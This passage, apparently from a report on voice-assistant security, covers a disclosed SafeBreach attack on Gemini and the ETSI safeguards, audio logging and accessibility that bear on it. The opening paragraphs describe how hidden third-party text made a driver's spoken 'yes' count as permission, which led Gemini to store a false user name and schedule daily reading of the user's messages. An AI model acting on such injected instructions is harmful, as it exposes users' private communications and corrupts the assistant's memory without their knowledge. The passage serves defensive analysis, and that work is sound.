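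SafeBreach concluded from its trials that Google's check probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission. The output contained the question about the window, so the check passed. But the output also contained text that a driver watching the road would never see, so a "yes" could make sense both as a reply to what the driver had heard and as a reply to the full output.

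Speaker verification could not have prevented this, because the voice was the owner's, and a detector of artificial speech would have accepted it too. The trick also gave access to functions that earlier attacks had not reached. SafeBreach had Gemini store a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's messages.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped these attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says the fix runs on Google's servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach published demonstrations but no success rates, so its report shows that the mismatch could be exploited, but not how reliably.

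SafeBreach describes the fix as targeting malicious messages. A more robust fix would also remove the mismatch, by having the device accept a spoken "yes" only as an answer to a question it has just read aloud in the user's language. The question should name the action, as in "Do you want me to open the bedroom window?", and third-party text should not be able to change its wording.

Requiring a tap on the screen avoids several of these problems because sound alone cannot produce a tap. It would probably have prevented SafeBreach's attack on a driver, who had no reason to touch the screen after hearing "are you there?". But Carlini and colleagues note that a screen makes a voice interface less useful. People often speak to a device because they are driving, cooking or unable to see the display.

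### Limits on what a voice can do

Any of these safeguards can fail, so it matters how much a voice command can do without further approval. An assistant that mistakes sound from a film for an order is a nuisance if it sets a timer, but it could let in a burglar if it unlocks the front door.

ETSI's 2026 draft requires access control for functions that can cause harm, with exceptions for the least harmful and least exposed ones. The required strength of authentication depends on how serious the harm could be and how exposed the component receiving the command is. When a person operates a device by hand in a fully controlled place, the draft requires no authentication if the possible harm is low, a basic level if it is medium and a normal level if it is high. When a command arrives over a public network, the draft requires the normal level if the possible harm is low and an enhanced level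 if it is medium or high.

Under the draft, an assistant should also grant only the permissions that its purpose requires, and it must be possible to revoke them. A note weakens this rule by allowing an assistant whose purpose justifies a single role for everyone to grant that role all the necessary permissions. The authentication requirement applies only where the manufacturer's policy restricts permissions. A manufacturer might therefore argue that anyone who speaks to its device is simply "the user". The protection the standard gives will depend on whether regulators accept that argument for a device that can open a door.

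The 2024 ETSI specification addresses commands that take effect late. If the network fails after a user gives an order, the device must not send the order once the connection returns without telling the user. By then, the user may have done the job by hand, or may have left the room, leaving nobody to notice the result.

Turning off the microphone removes nearly every risk from sound while it is off. Both ETSI documents require a way to do this, and the 2026 draft adds that only a physical control on the device may turn the microphone back on, so that an attacker cannot do it remotely. But in the survey in *Alexa versus Alexa*, only 6% of users said they systematically followed security procedures such as switching off the microphone at night.

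### Keeping the sound for later

A transcript cannot show why a device acted. If the log contains "open the garage", the owner may have said it, a television may have played something similar, or the recogniser may have output the phrase when nothing like it was said. An investigator can use the audio to distinguish these cases, and may find the low-frequency traces described earlier if the command was ultrasonic. A recording is even more useful when the device uses an audio-language model that never produced a transcript.

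The stored audio has to be exactly what the recogniser received, because MP3 compression could destroy a hidden command. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, a five-second command takes up 160 kilobytes. Twenty commands a day come to about 1.2 gigabytes a year, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because the same archive would contain private conversations recorded during false wake-ups. ETSI's 2024 specification forbids a device or its manufacturer's service from retaining voice recordings, or anything derived from them, without the user's explicit consent. An archive for security checks would therefore have to be optional. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the audio behind commands that spent money, sent a message or unlocked something, store it on the device and delete it after a few weeks. The recordings would help to explain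 an incident and correct the fault, but they would not prevent the first attack.

### People who depend on voice

When the system rejects a spoken command, most users can type it instead. Someone who is paralysed or cannot see a screen may not be able to, and some of the safeguards that seem strongest would exclude them. A blind user cannot read a confirmation on a display. A person who cannot move their hands cannot press the button that turns a microphone back on, so a visitor who mutes the assistant could leave them without a way to call for help.

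A system that responds only to human voices would exclude people who cannot speak and use a device that speaks for them. A perfect detector of artificial speech would reject every command they give, and a speaker verifier would reject their commands if the device's voice changed. Assistants could solve this by letting users register the device, preferably over a direct digital connection so that the assistant doesn't have to accept every similar voice in the room.

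Warnings can also exclude people by being hard to understand. *I'm trying not to get hacked* reports that researchers have rarely studied whether security notices are accessible to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, although adapting other kinds of notices for them has proved beneficial. In one survey, most Echo owners did not know what a coloured light on the device meant, and such a light is unlikely to work better for someone who finds abstract signals difficult.

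A disabled person who relies on a voice assistant to lock the door, control the heating and make calls has more to lose from a hidden command than someone who uses it to play music, and may be less able to undo the damage. Such a person needs a second way to approve risky actions that suits their abilities, such as a switch they can press with their head, a paired device on their wheelchair or a trusted relative's phone. Requests for light, music or help should need no approval, because wrongly refusing them can do more harm than obeying a false command.
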